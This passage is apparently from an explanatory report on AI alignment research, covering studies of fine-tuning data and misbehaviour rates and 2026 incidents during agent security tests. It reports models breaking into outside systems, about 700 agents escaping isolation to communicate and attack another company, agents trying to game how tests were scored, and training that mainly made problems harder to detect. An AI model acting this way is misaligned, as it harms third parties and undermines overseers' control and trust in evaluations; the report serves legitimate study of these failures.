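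When Kutasov and colleagues trained a model on about 10,000 example scenarios in which the assistant behaved well, misbehaviour in the tests fell only from 22% to 15%. Selecting the examples by their scores from the preference model (the reward model used in Claude's training) worked even less well. The researchers suggest that the preference model, like Claude itself, had a poor sense of appropriate behaviour in such situations.

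Better-written examples, in which the assistant explained its values, reduced the rate of misbehaviour on the test to about 3%, and a larger set of them reduced it to about 1%. But training on scenarios like those in the test did not reduce misbehaviour in separate automated audits, and mainly made the problem harder to detect. A much smaller dataset, in which a user faced an ethical dilemma and the assistant gave advice without using tools, did as well on the test and better in the audits.

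This is a problem for any guarantee based on distance between prompts. What the model learned from the advice conversations carried over to test scenarios that looked very different, while the imitation scenarios looked similar to the test but had only a narrow effect. Most of these experiments trained models to imitate written responses rather than to learn from comparisons, though Kutasov and colleagues report similar effects when they used the same prompts in reinforcement learning.

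What a model does in new settings also depends on what it learned before preference training. Li, Wichers and colleagues (2026) found in *Model Spec Midtraining* that two models with identical alignment fine-tuning can end up with different values, depending on which documents they were trained on beforehand. Because the fine-tuning data are the same for both models, no calculation from those data alone could distinguish them.

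The effects of such early training don't always last. In Kutasov and colleagues' experiments, the benefit of training on documents about good AI behaviour survived later reinforcement learning. But OpenAI's *How far does alignment midtraining generalize?* reports that similar effects in the model it studied tended to disappear after reasoning training and did not carry over to more realistic tests of chat and agent behaviour.

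### Incidents during tests of agents

In 2026, several AI models entered outside computer systems during security tests. In September, Anthropic published an assessment of four incidents involving its Claude models. The models had been told they were in a simulation without internet access, but a configuration error had connected them to the real internet. Anthropic concluded that the models had interpreted evidence in ways that justified continuing and had pursued their tasks recklessly.

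The incidents show how little an average can reveal. They occurred in seven test runs, and a search of about 481 million transcripts found no other case as severe. Counting each of those runs as a loss of 1 point would lower the average over all the transcripts by about 0.000000015 points. The failures were rare mainly because most of the transcripts came from quite different situations. When Anthropic recreated the conditions of one incident, the model involved took a severely harmful action about 80% of the time, and two newer models did so about 30% of the time.

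The assumption that fails most clearly is that the tests represent the conditions a model will meet. Anthropic had never tested its models in a security exercise that mixed signs of simulation with signs of reality and had no permitted solution. It looked for a cause in the models' training and found no definitive one. Biased reasoning appeared in some transcripts from reinforcement learning, but it did not become more common during training, and additional alignment training reduced it. This evidence does not show that preference optimization caused the incidents.

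A larger incident involved agents that OpenAI was testing. *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), by the independent AI evaluator METR, reports that about 1,200 agents that should have been isolated from one another found a way to communicate, and about 700 of them took part in an attack on another company. METR concluded that they were mainly trying to learn how the test was scored. Many of the agents had impossible tasks, which the test's designers had not intended.

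The standard guarantee assumes that prompts are drawn independently and that each response affects only its own reward. Those assumptions also failed in this incident, because one agent's messages became part of the situation that hundreds of other agents faced. A failure rate measured on agents working alone would therefore not have predicted the outcome.

METR's investigation did not cover earlier incidents during training, so it does not establish what role training played. The technology news site The Decoder reports that METR wants investigations of such incidents to examine whether the misbehaviour can be traced to particular reinforcement learning runs.
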